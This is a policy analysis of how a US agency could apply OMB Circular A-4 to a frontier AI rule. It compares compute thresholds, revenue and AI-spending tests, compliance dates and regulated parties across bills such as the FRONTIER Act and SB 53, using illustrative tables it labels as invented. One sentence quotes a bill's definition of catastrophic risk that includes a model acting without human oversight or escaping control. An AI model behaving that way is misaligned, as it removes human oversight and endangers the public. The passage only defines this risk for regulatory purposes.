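# Choosing compute thresholds, coverage and compliance dates for a federal frontier AI rule under Circular A-4

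## Circular A-4 and the four choices in a frontier AI rule

Circular A-4 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on how US federal agencies should estimate the costs and benefits of a regulation before they issue it. Much of the guidance concerns the alternatives analysis, in which an agency works out what stricter and looser versions of a rule would cost and achieve. Agencies often settle on one version early, and OMB wants them to compare it with the alternatives before they commit to it.

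Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and bills in Congress would give a federal agency power to decide which of them a rule covers. An agency writing such a rule has to decide how much training computation brings a model under it, whether companies with little revenue or AI spending are exempt from some of the duties, and when the duties begin. It also has to decide whether the duties fall on the companies that develop the models, the cloud companies that rent out the computers, or the makers of the chips.

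### What an impact analysis is, and when an agency owes one

In a regulatory impact analysis, an agency predicts the good and bad consequences of a rule and compares them with those of other rules it could have written. Clark (2025) writes in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* that the analysis should help the agency learn whether the benefits are likely to justify the costs, and which alternative has the highest net benefits (benefits minus costs). It should also make the agency accountable to the public and create a record supporting its choice. Jeffrey Clark wrote the guidance as acting head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews draft rules. He adds that careful analysis sometimes leads an agency to choose a stricter or looser rule than it first had in mind.

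The duty to do the analysis comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993. Under the amended order, the White House's *Regulatory Planning and Review* (2025), an agency must give OIRA an assessment of the potential costs and benefits of any "significant" rule. If the rule may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or may materially harm, among other things, a sector of the economy, competition, jobs or public safety, the agency must also quantify costs and benefits as far as it can, assess the feasible alternatives, and explain why it prefers its own plan. An order by President Biden temporarily raised the $100 million threshold to $200 million. *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, from the think tank EPI, reports that President Trump revoked that order.

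A frontier AI rule might bind only a handful of companies, so compliance costs alone may not reach $100 million a year. But the order refers to the rule's effect on the economy, which includes benefits as well as costs, and a rule that materially harmed competition among AI companies would qualify regardless of the dollar amount. OIRA would very probably call the rule significant in any case, because the order also covers rules that raise "novel legal or policy issues". For rules under $100 million, Clark treats the Circular's principles as relevant but less formally binding, and he wants the amount of analysis to match the size of the rule. For rules above $1 billion, the Circular also requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty.

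Congress's choice of agency no longer matters much for OIRA review. The Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and other independent regulators used to be exempt. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 ended that exemption, and Clark gave them until April 21 of that year to comply in full. OIRA generally has up to 90 days to review a draft, and it can send the draft back if the analysis is poor. Courts play a smaller part because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, though Clark cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Michigan v. EPA* for the general default rule that agencies must consider costs when they regulate.

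### Which version applies

Joshua Bolten, then the director of OMB, sent the Circular to agency heads on September 17, 2003. In *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*, Bolten (2003) presented it as a refinement of a "best practices" document from 1996. OMB issued a new version in November 2023 and rescinded the old one in a Federal Register notice. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to ordinary final rules only from January 1, 2025, and OMB withdrew it in February 2025.

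February 2025 is the better date for the rescission of the 2023 Circular A-4, although Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, puts it in January, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14192. Section 6(b) of that order, signed on January 31 and published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15, which it dates to February 12, 2025.

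The 2003 text still applies. OMB's list of memoranda runs to June 24, 2026 and has no further entry on Circular A-4. OMB's *Circulars* page still offered the 2023 version in May 2026, but the page seems to be out of date, because it also offered the 2023 version of Circular A-94, a companion document on federal programs. OMB had rescinded that version in April 2025. Clark's guidance to the independent agencies also fits the 2003 text, because he asks for results at its discount rates of 3% and 7%, whereas the 2023 version had a default of 2%.

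A discount rate converts future costs and benefits into present values, so the change matters for any rule whose main benefit is preventing a disaster years from now. A benefit of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 today at 2%, $74 at 3% and $51 at 7%. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still argues for updating the guidance, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

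Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to name at least ten existing ones for repeal and to offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) applies this to fiscal year 2025 and later years. The offset requirement adds a pressure that Circular A-4 doesn't. Under the Circular, a stricter option that costs $50 million more and brings $80 million more in benefits is the better option, but the order also requires the agency to find another $50 million in savings. The order exempts regulations that concern a national security function, and whether a frontier AI rule qualifies may depend on which agency writes it and why.

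### The alternatives OMB lists

Under the 2003 Circular, an agency that has decided a problem calls for federal regulation should explore changes to some or all of the rule's features. The Circular groups these changes under nine headings.

- Different choices defined by statute: if a law fixes a requirement and the agency wants to go further, it should analyse the range of options the law leaves open, including the fixed requirement itself.
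- Different compliance dates: the agency should vary the day on which duties begin, since both costs and benefits can depend on it.
- Different enforcement methods: it should compare ways of securing compliance, such as inspections, periodic reports and penalties.
- Different degrees of stringency: it should study tighter and looser levels of the standard to see how costs and benefits change along the scale.
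- Different requirements for different sized firms: it should consider separate duties for large and small firms where the costs or benefits of covering them differ.
- Different requirements for different geographic regions: it should ask whether one national standard makes sense if costs or benefits vary from place to place.
- Performance standards rather than design standards: it should consider fixing the result that firms must achieve and leaving them to choose the means.
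- Market-oriented approaches rather than direct controls: it should consider fees, subsidies, tradable permits, changes in liability, or compulsory insurance.
- Informational measures rather than regulation: it should consider disclosure duties, standard tests and ratings, or information that the government publishes itself.

Many proposals for frontier AI fall under the last heading, because duties to publish a safety plan or report incidents are disclosure duties. Clark points out that information about safety practices doesn't make anyone safer by itself. It helps if companies respond by adopting better practices, which cost money. An agency that counts the resulting safety as a benefit must therefore count the cost of those practices as well as the few hours of paperwork.

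OMB leaves the number of alternatives to the agency's judgement, but advises that where the options lie along a continuous scale, the agency should generally analyse at least three: the one it prefers, a more stringent one with more benefits and presumably higher costs, and a less stringent one that costs less and presumably achieves less. Doing nothing does not count as the less stringent option. Clark explains that the analysis already compares the options with a world without the rule, so listing that world as an alternative adds no information.

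OMB welcomes analysis of more than three options. Its example in the Circular is from 1998, when the Department of Energy compared over 20 efficiency standards for a single class of refrigerator and found one with $200 more in net benefits per appliance than the worst of them. Training compute is also a continuous scale, so an agency could compare a dozen cutoffs.

### Total and incremental figures

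OMB asks agencies to report each option's total costs and benefits, measured against having no rule, and its incremental costs and benefits, measured against the next less stringent option. Suppose an agency is considering three compute cutoffs and knows the annual costs and benefits of each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Total benefit | Total cost | Total net benefit | Incremental benefit | Incremental cost | Incremental net benefit |
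|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cutoff (less stringent) | $100m | $40m | $60m | $100m | $40m | $60m |
| Middle cutoff | $160m | $70m | $90m | $60m | $30m | $30m |
| Low cutoff (more stringent) | $180m | $130m | $50m | $20m | $60m | −$40m |

Society would be $40 million a year better off with the middle cutoff than with the low one, because moving from the middle to the low adds $60 million of costs but only $20 million of benefits. An agency that compared the low cutoff only with no rule would still conclude that it should go ahead, because total benefits of $180 million exceed total costs of $130 million by $50 million. The total is positive because the net benefits of the earlier steps outweigh the loss from the last one.

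The same figures can also support more regulation. The high cutoff is the cheapest and has positive net benefits, but an agency that chose it would pass up a further step that costs $30 million and yields $60 million in benefits.

This pattern is common. In the Circular, OMB observes that as stringency increases, the cost of each extra step generally rises while its benefit may fall. AI rules could plausibly follow this pattern if the most dangerous models use the most training compute, since lowering the threshold would then extend coverage to less capable models. Whether they do depends on how well training compute tracks risk, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

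OMB also asks agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of each distinct provision in a rule. If a provision changes the effect of another, the agency should calculate the rule's net benefits with and without that provision. A single figure for all of a frontier AI rule's tests, reports, security and audits wouldn't show which of them were worth having.

### The baseline

Every figure in the table depends on the baseline, which is a prediction of what would happen without the rule. The baseline can differ from the present, because OMB wants the agency's best assessment of what would happen, including how the market will develop and what other regulations will apply.

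Frontier AI will keep changing even without a federal rule. Developers train larger models every year, so a fixed compute threshold that covers a few models when the agency writes the rule will cover more by the time the duties begin. Some developers also have safety duties under state law or the European Union's AI Act, and some test their models voluntarily. If a company would have run a test anyway, a federal duty to run it adds almost no cost and almost no safety. An agency that leaves such tests out of its baseline will overstate the rule's costs and benefits. If the agency is unsure whether voluntary testing would continue, it can present results against two baselines, one with the testing and one without.

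If Congress passes a law with a cutoff in it and the agency merely writes the detailed rule, the rule would seem to do very little compared with a world where the law already exists. Clark therefore tells agencies to use a "without-statute" baseline for the first rule under a new law, so that the analysis includes the effects of the law itself. To show how much of the result comes from its own decisions, the agency can add a second comparison with the law already in place, break the estimates down by provision, or do both.

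The analysis also has to identify a problem that the market won't fix. In AI, one common candidate is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the company causing it. A developer might lose its whole value in a catastrophe and still pay for only a small part of the damage. Another is asymmetric information, since outsiders can't easily see how a developer tested its model. Clark says agencies can't assume either one and should estimate how large the failure is. If they can't find a failure, he treats positive net benefits as a warning that the analysis has left out costs or made implausible assumptions.

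### Benefits nobody can price, and options the law forbids

An agency analyzing a real frontier AI rule would struggle to fill in the invented table's benefits column, because nobody has a good estimate of how much a given safety duty lowers the chance of a disaster. For this problem, OMB's Circular offers break-even analysis, also called "threshold" analysis, a term unrelated to compute thresholds. The agency calculates how large the unmeasured benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost, then asks whether the real benefit is likely to be larger.

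Suppose the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The break-even reduction in risk is the cost of the rule divided by the damage. With the low cutoff, the rule costs $130 million a year, so it would break even if it reduced the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.00013, or 13 in 100,000. Many people would readily believe that a rule on the most powerful AI systems could reduce the risk by that much.

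But they would be answering the wrong question if the agency could have chosen the middle cutoff. Moving from the middle cutoff to the low one costs $60 million. To break even, that step has to lower the annual risk by a further 6 in 100,000, entirely through the less capable models that only the low cutoff catches, which is much harder to believe. Break-even analysis works best one step at a time because totals are misleading.

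Break-even analysis is weak when the catastrophe is bad enough, because a tiny reduction in its probability would then justify almost any cost, and nobody can check whether a rule lowers a risk by one in a million. The agency can calculate how much the rule must reduce the risk, but it still has to find evidence that the rule would do so.

Sometimes the analysis will favour an option that the agency has no power to choose. For example, Congress might fix the cutoff at a number that turns out to be too low, or exempt companies below a certain revenue. OMB asks the agency to identify the legal constraint and estimate what society loses by it. Clark confirms that an agency may analyse options that its statute forbids when this would be useful to the public, and that analysis is generally required even where a statute leaves the agency no discretion. The agency must still obey the law, but Congress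 could use the estimate when deciding whether to amend it.

### Training compute

A developer builds a model by running a huge number of calculations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on its training data. This whole process is called a training run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP measures the amount of computation and is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

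For the most common type of language model there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26.

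That number and 10^25 are the two most common cutoffs in legal texts, and one is ten times the other. The figures below illustrate their size using Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used for the models of 2024 and 2025. At best, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. The figures assume that a developer gets 40% of that in practice and rents each chip for $2 an hour.

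| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on 20,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | about two weeks | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | about five months | $140 million |

These figures are rough but close to those from an actual training run. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 31 million H100 hours. The assumptions above would give 26 million hours for the same number of operations.

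The dollar figures cover only the final training run. They exclude staff, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments beforehand, so a company able to train at 10^26 FLOP has usually spent far more than $140 million. Newer chips also do more operations per dollar, so the cost of reaching a fixed FLOP cutoff falls over time. Companies that could not afford to cross it when the agency wrote the rule may do so a few years later.

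### The four choices

The compute threshold clearly falls under the Circular's heading on stringency, since a lower threshold covers more models and is therefore more stringent. Instead of a fixed number, the agency could choose a relative threshold, such as one tenth of the largest training run so far, which would rise as the industry grew. A relative threshold belongs in the comparison as a separate option because its costs would change differently over time.

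An entity test is a condition about the company. A rule might apply only to developers above a certain revenue, or it might give smaller ones lighter duties. Circular A-4 covers this under its heading on firm size, where OMB reasons that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A revenue test could exempt a small company that trains a very large model with investors' money, even though the compute cutoff would cover it.

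Circular A-4 gives compliance dates their own heading. An agency can start every duty on one day or phase them in, perhaps with reporting first and outside audits later, or with large companies first. Delay usually lowers the cost of complying, but it also leaves a period without protection. AI is developing so fast that a whole generation of models may come out during a one-year delay.

The 2003 Circular A-4 has no heading for the regulated party, the company on which the law places the duty. It is mostly written as though the agency already knows whom it is regulating, as it generally would with a power plant or a car factory. In AI, the agency can choose to place duties on the developer, the compute provider that rents out the machines, or the chipmaker. It could also divide the duties, so that a developer tests its model while a compute provider reports very large training runs to the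 government.

The Circular still leaves room for this, because OMB asks agencies to explore changes to any of a rule's features and the nine headings are only suggestions. In some cases the choice fits under enforcement methods, because a report from a compute provider is a way of checking what developers do. In others it changes the duty itself. A chipmaker can't test a model it has never seen, so moving the duty to chipmakers means writing a different one. Clark allows for alternatives made up of "different combinations of provisions", which is probably the best description of such an option. The agency must also avoid double counting, because a compute provider may pass its costs on to developers through higher prices, and counting both the provider's expense and the price rise would count the same money twice.

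Three versions of each of the four choices would make 81 possible rules. Circular A-4 says that an agency can't analyse every combination and should pick reasonable ones. The practical course is to start from the preferred rule, vary one choice at a time, and then test together the pairs that clearly affect each other. The compute cutoff and the entity test are one such pair, since lowering the cutoff adds little cost if the revenue test exempts most of the companies that the lower cutoff would otherwise cover.

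## Thresholds and exemptions written into laws and bills

Legislators have already written many of the options an agency would have to compare. Nearly all the American laws and bills start at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act starts at 10^25. The texts differ much more on which companies owe the heavier duties. Some decide this by the cost of the training run and others by the company's revenue, while a House bill of July 2026 combines revenue with spending on AI.

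Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated that bill's predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a discussion draft in June 2026. In July they introduced the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers only frontier AI, as H.R. 9925.

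| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Company size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models over 10^25 operations, presumed to pose systemic risk | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100m in training cost | None |
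| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500m in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, binding from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Main duties above $500m in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature; signature unconfirmed | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | No duties at or below $50m in annual revenue; heavier duties above $500m |
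| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026, not enacted | Over 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending |

The status of Illinois's SB 315 is uncertain. It was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act later listed it among the state "statutes" that the Act would override. That may mean the governor had signed it, but congressional staff could easily use the word for a bill that had only passed the legislature, so an agency would need to check the state's records.

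### What counts towards the cutoff

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which roughly means risk large enough to affect the whole European market, but its developer can try to show that it doesn't. The European Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it is as capable or as widely used as those above it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no such procedure, so they cover a harmless model just above their threshold but not a dangerous one trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations. An agency should therefore treat the European approach as a separate option, not just as a lower threshold. It lets officials correct mistakes but leads to arguments over individual models.

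President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the reporting cutoff for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at a thousandth of the general cutoff. Neither of the two House texts includes a similar cutoff.

Fine-tuning makes the counting harder. Developers often take a model someone else trained and adjust it with much less additional training. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it. The startup has arguably become a frontier developer if the original run counts, but it is far below the threshold if only its own training counts.

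Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning exceeded a separate compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A federal agency would have to decide when fine-tuning brings a company under the rule before it counted the companies each threshold would cover, because far more companies fine-tune large models than train them.

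### From the cost of a run to the size of a company

SB 1047 covered a model only if training it cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing, regardless of the developer's size. A state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out.

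A fixed training-cost threshold exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. If the rental price of an H100 falls from $2 an hour to below about $1.43, a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million and is no longer covered, although the model is no safer. A fixed revenue threshold has the opposite effect, covering more companies over time as inflation and growth raise their revenues.

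After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislators added revenue to their definition of a large developer. An early version of SB 53 used compute alone. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then added a revenue test of $100 million a year to spare smaller startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. According to the committee's later analysis, they also narrowed the bill by dropping independent audits from 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust coverage by regulation. New York made a similar change. Its legislature first defined a large developer by more than $100 million of spending on compute, but the amended act uses $500 million of revenue. Both states regulate only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*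 from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The June draft went further and applied a revenue test to every duty on developers. To be a frontier developer, a company and its affiliates needed more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and a large frontier developer needed more than $500 million. A lab with no revenue was outside the draft, however large its models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The post estimates that practically every developer was then either above $500 million or not covered at all, which would have left the lighter tier almost empty.

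### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The July bill dropped the revenue test for basic duties. Any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Companies with higher revenue have additional duties, and those in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Company test, over the preceding 36 months | Duties added |
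|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
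| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

In the middle tier, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. In the top tier, a licensed organisation assesses whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

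A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. The large tier begins at about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of AI spending a year, averaged over three years, and the very large tier at about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. The large tier's revenue threshold is about a thirtieth of what it was in the June draft. The spending test mostly determines which companies reach a higher tier. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended the spending test in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office as a way to reach only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

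The 36-month window also makes a company's status more stable. Each company's figures must be recalculated on the first day of every month, but a company that spends $1 billion in a short period stays above the spending threshold for three years. Under the June draft, a single year of poor sales could have released a company from its duties.

AI spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company records it as an expense or an investment. The definition leaves open how to divide the cost of a data centre that a company uses both for training and to serve customers. That division could determine the tier of a company whose AI spending is near $1 billion or $10 billion.

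The four companies below are invented, and each has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue per year | AI spending over three years | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $0 | $3bn | Basic duties | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Startup | $30m | $1.5bn | Basic duties | Not covered | Large |
| Software company | $800m | $700m | Heavier duties | Large | Basic duties |
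| Leading developer | $4bn | $15bn | Heavier duties | Large | Very large |

The July bill closes only part of the gap for a lab without revenue. The research lab has spent three times the amount needed for the large tier but stays outside it because it sells nothing. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to outsiders, so while it keeps its models in-house, its only regular obligation is to report critical incidents. The bill requires reports on the risks of internal use only from the large tier up, although they would suit this lab better than almost any other company.

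The software company, by contrast, would have fewer duties under the FRONTIER Act. California requires it to publish a safety framework, but it spends too little on AI to count as large under the bill, which would also override the state laws on these subjects. An agency would have to record this change as a cost saving and a loss of benefits, although the law would mostly add costs and benefits.

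### A power to raise the thresholds but not to lower them

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act allows a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to increase the bill's compute cutoff, revenue amounts and spending amounts by regulation. The section does not authorize the Under Secretary to reduce them. The Under Secretary must review the numbers at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis.

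Under the bill, the Under Secretary should set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. In choosing the level, the Under Secretary must take into account advances in algorithms and hardware, the changing cost of training, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned.

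Some of these factors can favour a lower cutoff. Suppose better algorithms let developers match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using half as many. Models as dangerous as those the bill was written for would then fall below the cutoff, and the criteria would support lowering it to 5 × 10^25. The Under Secretary would have to leave it at 10^26 and ask Congress to act.

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, without limiting the direction of the changes. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 and makes recommendations, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

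If the Under Secretary prefers to raise the cutoff to 3 × 10^26, the agency can analyse 10^26 as the stricter alternative and 10^27 as a looser one, since both are legal. If the preferred cutoff is 10^26, every lower cutoff is illegal, but the agency may still analyse 10^25 to show what society loses because of the legal limit. It can also analyse a stricter alternative at the same cutoff by making the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the bill requires it to write, more demanding.

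Raising the compute cutoff and raising a dollar amount both make the law less stringent, but their effects differ enough that each change needs its own estimate of incremental costs and benefits. If the large tier's spending test rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, a company that spends between those amounts drops to the basic tier but still reports incidents. If the compute cutoff rises above the compute used for a developer's largest model, the law no longer covers that developer. It would stop reporting incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could not use section 8 to halt the model in an emergency.

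The Under Secretary couldn't replace the compute cutoff with a test of what models can do, restore a special cutoff for biology, or drop the revenue condition to bring the research lab in the table into the large tier. It is less clear whether a regulation could set a relative threshold, such as 10^26 or one tenth of the largest training run so far, whichever is greater. That cutoff could never fall below the number in the statute, but it would move without a new decision each time, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to allow that when it asked for a published review every two years.

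The bill is also unclear on whether the Under Secretary can reverse an increase. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and it proved too high, returning to 3 × 10^26 would be a decrease from the threshold then in force but still an increase over the number in the statute. An agency unsure whether it could undo a mistake would have a reason to raise the threshold in small steps, and the analysis should count that uncertainty against a large increase.

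Leaving the thresholds unchanged would get less scrutiny than raising them. An increase is a regulation, so it goes through public comment and, if it is significant, through OIRA with an analysis of costs and benefits. A decision not to raise them needs only a notice on the department's website. However, Executive Order 14192 gives the department a reason to raise them, because an increase would probably count as a saving that it could set against the cost of other new rules.

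### The bills of late 2026

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since the July text. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. The article compares the revised bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the July bill.

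Each is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, but they would reach those developers in different ways.

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and has no binding federal safety standards. The July tiers may or may not survive in it, so an agency shouldn't carry those numbers over without checking.
- The MONITOR Act covers developers that want to release an advanced model, since each such model would need government approval first. Schiff introduced it on December 3, as Targeted News Service reported. In September, in an essay about independent monitors inside AI companies, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for legislation to make them "a requirement of all companies".
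- The SAFE AI Act covers what its sponsors call frontier labs. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally as well as before release. The law would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Hashim and colleagues give no compute, revenue or spending cutoff for any of the three. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE outline, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), gives none either. In it, Jacobs says only that the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes", and Beyer says the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

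The bills nevertheless add options that the earlier texts lack. A duty that begins with internal use would cover a research lab that sells nothing. Licensing each model makes coverage depend on the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers depend on the company's accounts. The SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing new ones. The rule might then restrict compute as well as use it to decide who is covered.

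### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 covers six companies, listed by name. No other instrument discussed here lists the companies it covers. Such a list is easy to apply, because nobody has to count operations or audit a company's spending. But it goes out of date quickly, since a seventh company could train the largest model in the world and stay outside the accord until somebody added it.

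An accord also depends on the companies' continued agreement. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups welcomed the leading labs' recent voluntary commitments to transparency, but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress for mandatory audits and government-set standards.

### The baseline in December 2026

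SB 53 belongs in the baseline of any federal rule proposed today because it already binds developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how California is working out its implementation. The RAISE Act also belongs in the baseline because New York has enacted it, although its duties don't begin until January. Illinois SB 315 should be included if the governor signed it, and the EU AI Act should be included to the extent that it changes what American developers do.

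Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 do not belong in the baseline because neither has legal force, but both remain useful as options. The federal bills are also options. The July FRONTIER Act was referred to committee on July 23 and is still pending there (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

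Federal practice outside legislation is harder to classify. An executive order of early June 2026, identified in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers could work with agencies on national security assessments and that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Six months later, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

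The agency can't know whether the administration will keep up that demand, so it has good reason to use two baselines, one in which the accord and the White House's demands last and one in which they lapse. Much of a new rule's effect would fall on developers outside the six named companies under the first baseline, and on the six as well under the second.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, federal duties would replace state ones, so the agency should count only the difference between them as a cost of the federal law. For a company that already publishes a safety framework in California, the federal framework requirement would add little cost, and most of the new cost would come from the audits, the registration and the licensed assessors. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could also override three state laws on frontier developers.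 Under the bills of late 2026, stronger state laws would stay in force, so an agency would have to identify which duties a company could meet once for both governments and which it would have to perform twice.

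## Counts and forecasts of the models and developers each cutoff covers

An agency comparing compute cutoffs needs to count both the models above each cutoff and the companies that trained them. Compliance cost depends mostly on the number of companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer with ten covered models writes one safety framework and pays for one yearly audit, though it publishes a report for each model.

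Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. In mid-2025 it listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. These models came from 12 developers.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 | Of these, estimated above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 1 |
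| Meta, Inflection, Mistral, Z.ai | 2 each | 0 |
| Nvidia, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei | 1 each | 0 |
| Total: 12 developers | 33 | 2 |

Three companies trained 19 of the 33 models. Seven of the 12 developers were American, and the others were Chinese, French or Saudi. Four of the smaller developers (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia) had no model above 2 × 10^25. Doubling the cutoff to that level would have exempted a third of the developers but only about a quarter of the models.

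The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 may be below 10^26, because Epoch AI thought its true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Elsewhere Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, which brings the total to three models from two developers.

The real number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher. Leading companies now publish little about their training runs, and eight of the OpenAI and Google models on the 2025 list have no numerical estimate. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven labs with frontier models in May 2026, five of them American. Sexton did not select them by training compute, but seven is a reasonable guess at how many developers had passed 10^26 by then.

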